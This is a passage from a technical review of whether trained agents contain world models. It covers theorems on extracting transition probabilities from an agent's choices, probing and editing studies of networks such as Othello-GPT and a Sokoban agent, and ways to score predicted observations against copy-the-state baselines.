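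Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the closed lid and pulling it and one for the result. The first action adds another, so N pulls make a goal of depth 2N + 1. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability of the transition.

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, which means 25 pulls, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.10. This is loose for a perfect agent, whose switching point is always within one of the expected number of openings, so the real error is at most 0.04. The bound is more informative about poor agents. If δ is 0.9, the agent may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, but at n = 501 the bound is again 0.10. An agent that often fails can therefore still yield an accurate estimate of P, as long as its failure rate does not rise on very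 long goals.

For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. With P = 0.01, and δ = 0 and n = 51 as before, it is about 0.02, twice the probability. Suppose that the lid pinches the agent's hand once in a hundred pulls. In 25 pulls, the most likely number of pinches is zero, with a probability of 0.78, so a perfect agent makes the same choices on these goals as one that treats pinches as impossible. Their choices first differ at 69 pulls, a depth of 139. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited horizon or some failures need not learn every unlikely transition, which is a problem if the unlikely transition is the harmful one.

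### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative at depth 1. Richens and colleagues tested whether this was a weakness of the proof by considering agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. They proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model.

Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result. To get the lid open at the next step, it should pull if pulling is more likely to work than pushing, whether pulling works 30% or 90% of the time. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given probability. If a perfect agent pulls, an observer can infer that pulling is at least as likely to open the lid as pushing, but this ranking puts no limit on either probability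 taken alone.

### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the algorithm on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The algorithm then gave the agents either-or goals and estimated the transition probabilities from their answers.

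With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Longer goals helped the experienced agents more. Increasing the depth from 10 to 600 cut their error from 0.066 to 0.031, but reduced the error for agents with 500 steps of experience only from 0.171 to 0.155. The remaining error presumably came from gaps in what the agents had learned, which longer goals cannot correct.

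Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked, and its average error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 4%. Good average performance may therefore be enough for extraction in practice, at least in an environment this small.

However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, so this was a fair test of extraction. It showed that an observer can recover a model that is known to be there, but it did not show that a model-free agent has one.

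### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent's choices are less informative when it picks its first action at random, because it can hedge between the alternatives. Cifuentes shows that the probabilities of its choices still reveal the transition function if δ is below 1/2. The limit is 1/2 because an agent that tosses a coin on an either-or goal succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best policy, yet its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. For a perfect agent, 25 attempts and P = 0.5, it is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 in the original result.

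The goals Cifuentes needs are also much simpler. "At most k of 25 pulls, or more than k" covers more than 33 million possible sequences of openings and failures. A goal with only two sequences also works, such as "the lid opens on the first pull, or it fails s times in a row". With the stiff lid, a perfect agent prefers three failures (probability 0.34) to one opening (0.3), but prefers one opening to four failures (0.24). Those two choices imply that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32, a tighter range than the ten-pull goals gave. This makes the premise much easier to accept, because the agent has to be competent at far fewer things.

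The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, and calls this counterintuitive. It holds because the goals still refer to the true states. Since the goals have no deadline, an agent that cannot tell where it is can move at random until it reaches the right state, and it may succeed without ever knowing it. It only has to pick the likelier alternative at the start. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking time might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations and every state looked the same, an agent could perform perfectly without any information about the transition probabilities. So the theorem doesn't show that agents in partly hidden environments must track the hidden state, which in the original chest game would be the lock.

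### From the policy to a model in use

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. People can still train agents without giving them a model, but on this view such agents will have to learn one anyway, and its accuracy limits what they can do. The significance of this conclusion depends on what the argument assumes about an agent's competence and on what "contain" means.

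The goals in the proof resemble quiz questions about probabilities. After the agent's first move, skill hardly matters. Cifuentes observes that the agent only has to understand the arithmetic of which alternative is more likely. It is not very surprising that an agent that answers such questions well has information about the probabilities. The substantial assumption is that capable agents would answer them well, but an agent trained only to fetch coins from chests might not. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, that other sets would probably work too, and that researchers can measure competence.

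The agent also has to commit to a choice before it has any experience of the task. If it could pull the lid a few dozen times first, it could start out ignorant and still choose well. This is compatible with something like Brooks's position, because an agent that can easily consult its environment has less need to know about it in advance. Richens and colleagues say that where it isn't feasible to learn the dynamics beforehand, agents will have to do some of their learning while doing the task.

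The theorem shows that an agent contains a world model in the sense that its policy as a whole determines the transition probabilities. A railway timetable contains the trains' average speeds in the same sense, since anyone who knows the distances can calculate them, though the timetable doesn't list them. An agent could in principle store a separate answer for each goal, and the observer would extract the same transition function from it. Richens and colleagues infer that a sufficiently general network must encode a world model in its activations, because the activations produce the policy. But the activations during any one task need only determine the agent's choice in that task, so the theorem doesn't establish where researchers should look for the information or what form it takes.

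Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the result also doesn't show that the agent plans with a model or knows about its environment in any deeper sense. The extraction can also underestimate what an agent has learned, because an agent with an excellent model but a poor planner would make bad choices.

Oiling the lid would help show whether an agent calculates its choices from a stored probability or has a separate habit for each goal. An agent with a stored probability could adjust all its choices together by changing that one number, while an agent with separate habits would have to relearn them one by one. The theorem cannot be used to distinguish the two because it covers only environments that never change.

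### When the environment changes

According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. They argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an environment that stays the same.

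Suppose turning a key unlocks a chest and lights a lamp in the same time step. The lock might switch on the lamp, or the lamp's circuit might release the lock. Both arrangements can have the same transition function, so an agent could plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which is correct. If someone then breaks the circuit by removing the bulb, the key still opens the chest under the first arrangement but not under the second. The transition function still contains some causal information, since it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal information an agent needs to pursue many goals.

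## What has been found inside trained networks?

The theorems start from an agent's choices, so they don't show where or in what form a network might hold information about its environment. Researchers look for this information in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output. They train probes to predict facts about the environment from these numbers, then alter the numbers to see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

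### Reading a board from a list of moves

Much of this work goes back to a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares such as "A4" and "H6", without the rules or any picture of the board, and its task was to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening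 moves and left out every game that began with it.

To train a probe, researchers freeze the network's weights and run the network on many games. After each move, they record the activations at one layer, which in Othello-GPT are 512 numbers, and an ordinary program works out what is on each square. The probe is a small separate function that takes the 512 numbers and gives the probabilities that a particular square is black, white or empty. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, these probabilities are softmax(Wx), where x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights that produces one weighted sum for each answer, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts W to raise the probabilities of the correct answers.

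A probe's high score can be misleading for several reasons. The probe may have memorised its training examples, so researchers test it on data kept out of training. It may also be computing the board from activations that are little more than a scrambled copy of the moves. To check for this, researchers train an identical probe on a network with random weights. A flexible enough probe might even fit arbitrary labels, so researchers also shuffle the labels, pairing each set of activations with the answer to a different one. The probe should then fail.

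Li and colleagues held out a fifth of their examples for testing. Their linear probes did poorly, misclassifying at least 20% of squares in the trained network, compared with about 28% in an untrained one. A slightly larger probe, with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7% at the trained network's best layer, compared with 26% in the untrained network.

This gap shows that the activations encode the board, but the network might not use that information, as Balogh and Jelasity found in most of their chess networks. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. To change a white disc to black, for example, they adjusted the activations gradually until the probe's output for that square was black. They repeated the edit at each later layer because information about the original board would otherwise have re-entered the activations. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, they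 took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The training data contained no such boards, so the network must have been applying something close to the general rule.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that a linear probe works with different labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%. The new labels suit the task because whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe would also need to use whether the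 move number is odd or even. A linear probe can't combine the two facts because it only computes a weighted sum, and "mine" switches between black and white with each move. A probe may therefore fail simply because the researchers chose the wrong labels.

A linear representation also makes edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one vector to the activations at each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs this way.

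The probes can detect which squares are empty, but this information would not count as "learned" under the definition discussed earlier. A square is empty if its name has not yet appeared in the list of moves, which a weighted sum of the input can show. Disc colours are harder to work out because a disc can change colour many times. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and editing this information changes its predictions. This is a record of what an action changed, but the network computes it only after receiving the move.

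The predictions also depend on more than the board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the network uses both the board and some shortcuts.

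The basic finding has held up in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 case study of Othello-GPT, reports that a linear probe could read the board even when the network had a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and matched their activations to the board with up to 99% accuracy. Their matching method was unsupervised, using no labelled examples, which partly answers the objection that part of the world model may be in the probe.

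Othello-GPT contains a representation of the current board and uses it to predict which moves are legal. It was not trained to win, and these experiments didn't test whether it can predict the board several moves ahead.

### Belief states in a network

A complete list of moves determines the Othello board, but in the chest game the lock is hidden, so an agent needs probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol also learns to represent a belief state.

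Their first data source has three hidden states, one for each of the symbols A, B and C. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.9 or switches to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then produces the symbol of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. The network receives only the symbols. An ideal observer would update its belief η after each symbol x by the rule

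η' = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**).

Here η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. T^(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and producing x. **1** is a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up the entries so that the new beliefs sum to 1 after the division. This is Kaelbling and colleagues' rule without actions and with the prediction and update steps combined.

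An observer who starts with a belief of one third in each state and receives an A should update to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, the beliefs become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. If the B comes before the A, they become 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. Unlike with the latch, the order matters because the hidden state may change between symbols.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each new symbol squeezes the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy closer to one corner. Because this repeats with every symbol, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, an intricate pattern that contains smaller and smaller versions of itself. The researchers looked for this pattern inside the network.

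They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with four layers and 64 activations per layer. They then used ordinary linear regression to fit

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of activations after a given sequence, b is the correct belief, and W and c are the fitted weights. The points they recovered from the last layer reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design or its starting weights. It also appeared in held-out data when the researchers fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

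In this process, however, each belief gives different next-symbol probabilities, so a network that stored only the probabilities might have produced much the same picture. In the second process, many of the belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit. The process produces bits in groups of three: two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose an observer knows that the first bit of a group has just appeared. Whether it was 0 or 1, the next bit is equally likely to be either. But after a 0 the next two bits will be 00 or 11, and after a 1 they will be 01 or 10. The observer also has to work out where each group begins, and there are 36 belief states altogether.

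No single layer of the network contained all these distinctions, but the researchers could recover them with a regression on the activations of all the layers together. The distances between pairs of belief states in the recovered pattern closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. They matched differences in next-bit predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The comparison somewhat favours the beliefs, because the researchers had fitted the regression to them. Even so, no regression could have separated belief states that the activations did not distinguish. Although training rewarded only next-bit predictions, the network kept information that would matter only later, because it could not predict the third bit of a group without keeping track of the first.

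Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they say they haven't tested whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. The processes they studied were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For a board game or ordinary language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it.

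### Separate beliefs about separate facts

One way to compress a belief state is to split it into parts. Five chests, each locked or unlocked, have 32 possible combinations, so a full probability distribution over them takes 31 numbers. If the locks are independent, one probability per chest is enough.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network represents independent hidden processes jointly or separately. They used data generated by five such processes. Each symbol stood for one of 432 combinations of the processes' outputs, and nothing in the data marked which part came from which process. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10. Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by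 the end, when the directions for each process were nearly at right angles to those for the others. Larger networks with room for the joint belief gave similar results.

Separate beliefs lose information when the hidden facts are linked. If someone has unlocked one of two chests, but the agent doesn't know which, each is unlocked with probability 0.5. Those two probabilities leave out the fact that exactly one is unlocked. The researchers created such links by replacing some of the symbols with random ones. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, which made them less accurate. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. A large network's model of a complicated environment may therefore be a set of separate approximations that miss some of the connections. These experiments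 don't show whether the networks use the separate beliefs, and here too each belief comes with its own predictions for the next symbol.

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested whether networks with only 4,051 adjustable weights use the information found inside them. The data came in groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each effect matched the cause (both plus or both minus) with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context, and each context had its own symbols. At 0.8, the arithmetic is the same as for the latch, with plus and minus effects in place of clicks and silences. In one context, the researchers never trained the network to predict the cause from both effects, so it had to apply the method it had learned in the others.

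The 45 networks they trained did this fairly well, using an unexpected method. The step that combines information from different symbols roughly averages the two effects. An average shows which way the evidence points but not how much there is, since two pluses average to a plus. A later step, normalisation, accounts for the amount by dividing the activations by their overall spread. The spread is smaller after two effects than after one, mainly because the parts of the activations that identify the symbols partly cancel, so the division makes the evidence count for more. In the context with the gap in its training, the spread shrank only 67% as much, and the networks' predictions were too cautious.

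The researchers then pushed the activations along the direction that carried the evidence, and measured the predictions for both the cause and the effect that had not yet appeared. Bayes' rule relates these two predictions. If the effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, an edit that raises the probability of a plus cause to 0.9 should raise the probability of a plus effect to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The two predictions moved together much as the rule requires, and most closely in the context where the link between cause and effect was strongest. These networks therefore contain the belief, and their predictions depend on it. But the task was easier than the chest game in one respect, because the cause was a symbol that the networks often had to predict, whereas the game never prints whether the chest is locked.

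### Plans inside a model-free agent

The networks described so far only predict sequences, but an agent also needs to work out what its actions will do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, and its designers gave it no component for predicting the board. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations per grid square, and before each move it runs through all three layers three times, with each run called a tick.

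The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which direction. They trained others to predict whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. They took the labels from what the agent went on to do in 3,000 games and tested the probes on another 1,000. As a control, they trained similar probes on the raw description of the board, and these did far worse. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares helped the original probes little, which suggests that the network stores its forecast for each square in that square's activations.

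Across a whole board, the readings form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could follow these plans as they developed from tick to tick. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an early path turned out to be blocked and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the readings predicted its later actions better. During training, waiting began to help the agent solve more levels only once these representations had become reasonably clear.

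To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally chooses, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

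| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes box along the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, so the box result at layer 1 is much weaker evidence than the others. Overall, though, the agent's behaviour clearly depends on these representations.

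The edits pointed only to the first step of the long route, and the agent planned the rest. In the examples the researchers show, the plan they read after the edits followed the new route. This matters because Baltieri and colleagues showed that a small model can cover an agent's usual behaviour and nothing else, whereas this agent could plan onwards from a step it would not normally have taken.

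The probes still decode only forecasts of what the agent itself will do, not estimates of what every possible push would do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for such estimates in the weights of a separately trained network of the same design. They didn't need probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations with one value per square, and 59 of them carry parts of the plan. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers wiped these 59 channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

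Small tables of weights, called kernels, pass activity from each square to its neighbours. The kernel for "right" extends a path one square to the right, where a push to the right would move the box. Other kernels let a path turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which keep paths from crossing those squares. Negative values can also travel back along a path that leads nowhere and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model. Applying them repeatedly works much like a rollout.

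Directly editing the plan channels for box movements made the agent take a different action chosen by the researchers in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits using probe vectors. When the researchers made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. An agent with a separate stored habit for each situation would be very unlikely to solve a level so much larger than those it trained on.

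This is the best evidence here for an internal world model that includes the effects of actions, because the network represents future states of the board and the agent uses that information to choose its moves. But Sokoban is a favourable case, since it has no randomness or hidden state. The designers also helped the network by giving it a grid of activations that matches the board and making it use the same weights at every square, so it did not have to learn that a push works the same way everywhere. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

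### A language model's hidden states and its answers

Language models have no built-in grid. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, retains about the effects of actions. This is a fairly small model from 2024, and stronger models may behave differently. The researchers gave it a record of experiments in an artificial environment, then asked it a yes-or-no question. In the chest game, the record might show that turning a key releases the lock two steps later. The question would be whether the key acts directly on the lock or the effect takes two steps.

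They trained probes on the model's activations just before it answered, using 504 questions about 12 families of environments, and tested them on 360 questions about six other families. They randomised the names of actions and states each time so that a probe could not rely on a familiar name. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the wording of the question, without the record, and measured whether the model itself favoured "yes" or "no". The scores average the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose answer is "no", so guessing would score about 0.5 on a set containing both.

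| Source of the answer | Original environments | After renaming | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question alone | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| The model's own yes or no | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |

The activations contained much more information about the environment than the model's answers showed. Part of the difference may arise because the probe learned from 504 labelled examples, while the model answered without such training. The wording of the questions also made the answers much easier to predict, so the fairest measure of what the probe adds is the rise from 0.736 to 0.958. The probe did much worse on questions about effects whose delay had changed. The records contained the evidence needed to answer these questions, since a simple rule that compared matched trials got them all right, but a more flexible probe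 scored only 0.250. The probes had not learned to read a general representation of when effects occur.

In a second experiment, the same model chose actions for 100 steps, and the researchers compiled a list of the effects it had apparently discovered. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of entries that are correct with the share of real effects listed. When they accepted every proposed effect, the score was 0.196, with an average of 92 false entries. Prompting the model to think about causes lowered the score to 0.163. The score rose to between 0.678 and 0.727 when a separate program added an effect to the list only if the evidence supported it. Two simple planners with no language model scored 0.680 and 0.697, so having the language model choose the experiments made little difference.

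Zhang and colleagues did not probe the model's activations during these runs, so the model may not have had the relevant information when it chose its actions. They also did not edit activations in either experiment, which leaves open whether the information the probes found influenced the model's answers.

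## How is a prediction checked against what the environment returns?

Probes and interventions show what information a network holds and whether the network uses it. To find out whether an agent's predictions are correct, researchers have to compare them with what the environment does next. This is simplest when the rules are fixed and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose the chest's latch is reliable. Turning the key unlocks the chest, and the command "open the chest" opens it if it is unlocked and does nothing if it is locked.

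### A test, step by step

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,200 moves from recorded games of ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. For each move, they gave the model the task, the history, the current observation and the action, and told it to predict the next observation. The model reasoned step by step, then wrote its prediction between two markers so that a program could extract it. The researchers compared each prediction with what the game had returned and reported the percentage that were correct.

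An agent playing live has to state its prediction before its action runs. In a recorded game, the action has already run, so the tester only has to withhold the result until the agent has predicted it.

The test moves must also be new to the agent, and holding out single moves is not enough. An agent trained on the eleventh move of a game, in which the chest is already open, could easily guess the result of the tenth, "open the chest". In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore split whole games into training and test sets before extracting any examples.

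Recordings of good play contain few odd or mistaken actions. To cover more of them, Wang, Todd and colleagues followed a winning solution to each of 31 text games and recorded the result of every valid action along the way, including those that led off the winning path (*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, 2024).

### Getting the prediction

We can test an agent that uses language by asking it a question, but its answer depends on how well it can express what it has represented. *Tracking World States with Language Models*, a 2025 study of chess, proposes having a model read a list of moves and then write out the resulting position. A correct position is strong evidence that the model has tracked the board, but an error may only be a formatting mistake.

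Some tests check whether a model can recognise the true next observation, without asking it to write one. *R-WoM* (2025) offers models the true observation and a decoy, the most similarly worded observation from the same recording. The models chose correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Che and colleagues instead compared the probability a model assigned to the whole text of the true observation with the probability it assigned to a false one. As a check, they tested a model trained to predict true observations against one trained on observations from unrelated moves. The first assigned relatively more probability to the true observation, by an average of 9.19 on a natural-log scale, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 9,800. Recognising a correct observation is easier than producing one, so a good score on either test doesn't guarantee good predictions.

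Researchers can also use a probe to read a forecast from the agent's activations before the environment responds, as the Sokoban studies did for the agent's own later moves. The probe covers only the facts that its designers chose. An agent with a built-in predictor is easier to test. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network outputs a forecast at every step, and researchers can also get its forecast for an action that the agent would not have taken.

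### Comparing the prediction with the result

The strictest measure is an exact match between the prediction and the environment's reply. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to stand in for several text environments. Its predictions matched ALFWorld's replies exactly in 99.9% of cases, but matched those of another game, TextWorld, in only 70.6%. The researchers treat the TextWorld figure as a lower bound, because different sentences can describe the same state. When the model imitated software tools, 49% of its replies were exact matches, but it scored 79% on word overlap. Word overlap can overrate a wrong prediction, since "the chest is locked" and "the chest is unlocked" share three words out of four.

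Comparing embeddings allows for paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. In training, Che and colleagues counted a prediction as a match if its similarity to the true observation was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The two sentences about the chest could well pass this test too, since they describe the same object and differ by one prefix. A model can also learn to raise its training score without predicting any better, so Che and colleagues reported their results with a different measure.

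If the game exposes its state, a program can compare predicted facts with actual ones instead of comparing sentences. Wang, Todd and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, predict either the complete next state or only the facts that would change. With rules written by people, asking only for changes raised its accuracy from 63.5% to 73.9% on moves that changed nothing, but lowered it from 59.9% to 51.6% on moves that changed something. So any such score depends partly on the form of the answer. Comparing facts also lets researchers distinguish a wrong new value from a failure to change the old one. Most environments, including web pages, don't expose their state this conveniently.

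Many recent tests use a second language model as a judge. In Che and colleagues' test, the judge received the current observation, the action, the prediction and the actual result, and was told to ignore wording and decide whether the prediction was right about the action's effect. A prediction of success counts as wrong if the action fails, and so does a prediction that includes events that did not happen. Wrong guesses about things the agent could not have inferred, such as the contents of a container it has just opened, do not count against the prediction.

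This last rule is reasonable, but it affects what the score means. Suppose the agent predicts that the chest will open and be empty, but it opens and holds the coin. Che and colleagues' judge should accept the prediction. The judge in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) should reject it, because that judge tolerates an error only if it would not mislead the agent's next decision. Judges also make mistakes. When Che and colleagues used their judge model for another task, identifying steps where an agent had changed its mind, an independent review confirmed only 40 of 60 positive labels. Stricter instructions can help when the environment returns numbers. The judge in *VAGEN* (2025) accepts a predicted coordinate within 10 units of the true one.

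### Predicting that nothing changes

Suppose a test in the text game contains 100 commands. In 50 of them, the agent looks around or waits. In 30, it tries something that fails, such as opening a locked chest. In 18, an action works as usual, and in the other 2, the agent opens a chest fitted with a trap.

| Predictor | Looking or waiting (50) | Failed actions (30) | Successful actions (18) | Traps (2) | Total correct |
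|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no change | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Predicts that every action works | 50 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 68 |
| Accounts for locks but not traps | 50 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 98 |

A program that only repeats the current state gets 80% right without any information about chests. The second predictor scores lower, although it has learned what opening a chest does. The third scores nearly perfectly, but an agent that relied on it would set off every trap. The total score is therefore hard to interpret without the copying program's score and separate scores for failed actions and rare changes.

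*When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which forecasts answers in repeated clinical assessments, separates two of these quantities. Let p be the share of cases in which something changes, A the accuracy in those cases, and F the false-change rate, meaning the share of unchanged cases in which the forecast is a change. Then

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

Copying has A = 0 and F = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − p. The second predictor in the table has p = 0.2, A = 0.9 and F = 0.375, so its accuracy is 0.68.

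In the clinical data, one trained forecasting model differed from copying the current answer in only 2 of 281,952 cases. The question alone was a good guide to whether an answer would change. Ranking cases by how often each question's answer changes, with no information about the patient, put a changed answer above an unchanged one 79% of the time. Adding the patient's current answer raised this only to 83%. Similarly, a program could find most of the changes in the text game from the verb alone, because "open" often changes something and "look" never does. Researchers should therefore also compare an agent with a baseline that uses only the type of action.

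Copying the current state as the prediction is a strong baseline for agents too. One of the environments that Wang, Gao and colleagues used simulates running a company. Predicting that the company's cash, customers and open problems would stay the same scored 90.1 out of 100 one step ahead, compared with 92.7 for GPT-5.2 and 89.0 for one of the models they trained. Ten steps ahead, more had changed, so copying scored 59.2, compared with 69.5 for GPT-5.2 and 74.8 for the trained model.

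Trained predictors can end up copying the current state without being designed to. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined models that draw a phone's next screen after a tap or swipe. The models often drew something close to the current screen even when the real one changed a great deal, and this was more common for larger changes. To counter this, the researchers trained their own predictor to keep its forecast close to the next screen's representation and away from the current one's.

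A predictor can also forecast a change that has nothing to do with the action. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) counts a prediction as successful only if a judge can use it to pick the true next page over one that a different action would have produced. Wang, Gao and colleagues started from the same company history and followed three business strategies, then checked whether each prediction was closest to the outcome of its own strategy. Only one of the four models did significantly better than a forecaster that ignored the strategy, and the model that had scored 74.8 ten steps ahead did worse. A predictor can also get the action's effect right but wrongly change something else, as when it predicts that the chest opens and the lamp disappears. *Dual Exam* (2026) separately checks that the requested effect occurs and that other objects and facts stay as they were.

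### When the prediction is a code

The predictor in an agent of the Dreamer type works with compressed states, not with text or images. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, adapt this design to predict when a trained agent will fail. At each step, a recurrent network summarises what has happened so far. From this summary alone, the model outputs a probability distribution over the next compressed state, called the prior. Once the observation arrives, the model uses it to compute a second distribution, the posterior. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

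KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) ),

where p is the prior, q is the posterior and the sum runs over the possible states z.

In the unreliable latch example, the compressed state is the condition of the lock. After one click, the prior for "unlocked" is 0.8. A second click gives a posterior of 0.94 and a divergence of 0.08, while silence gives a posterior of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.22. The less expected result produces the larger divergence, but even an agent with perfectly correct beliefs has some divergence, because the observation gives it new information.

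Suppose the network that compresses the observations discards the clicks. The prior and the posterior then both stay at 0.5, so the divergence is always zero. This is a perfect score, even though the agent has learned nothing about the clicks. Training that rewards a small divergence can lead to this result, because the divergence shrinks when the code carries less information as well as when the predictions improve. Neither distribution comes from the environment, so comparing them cannot reveal what both leave out.

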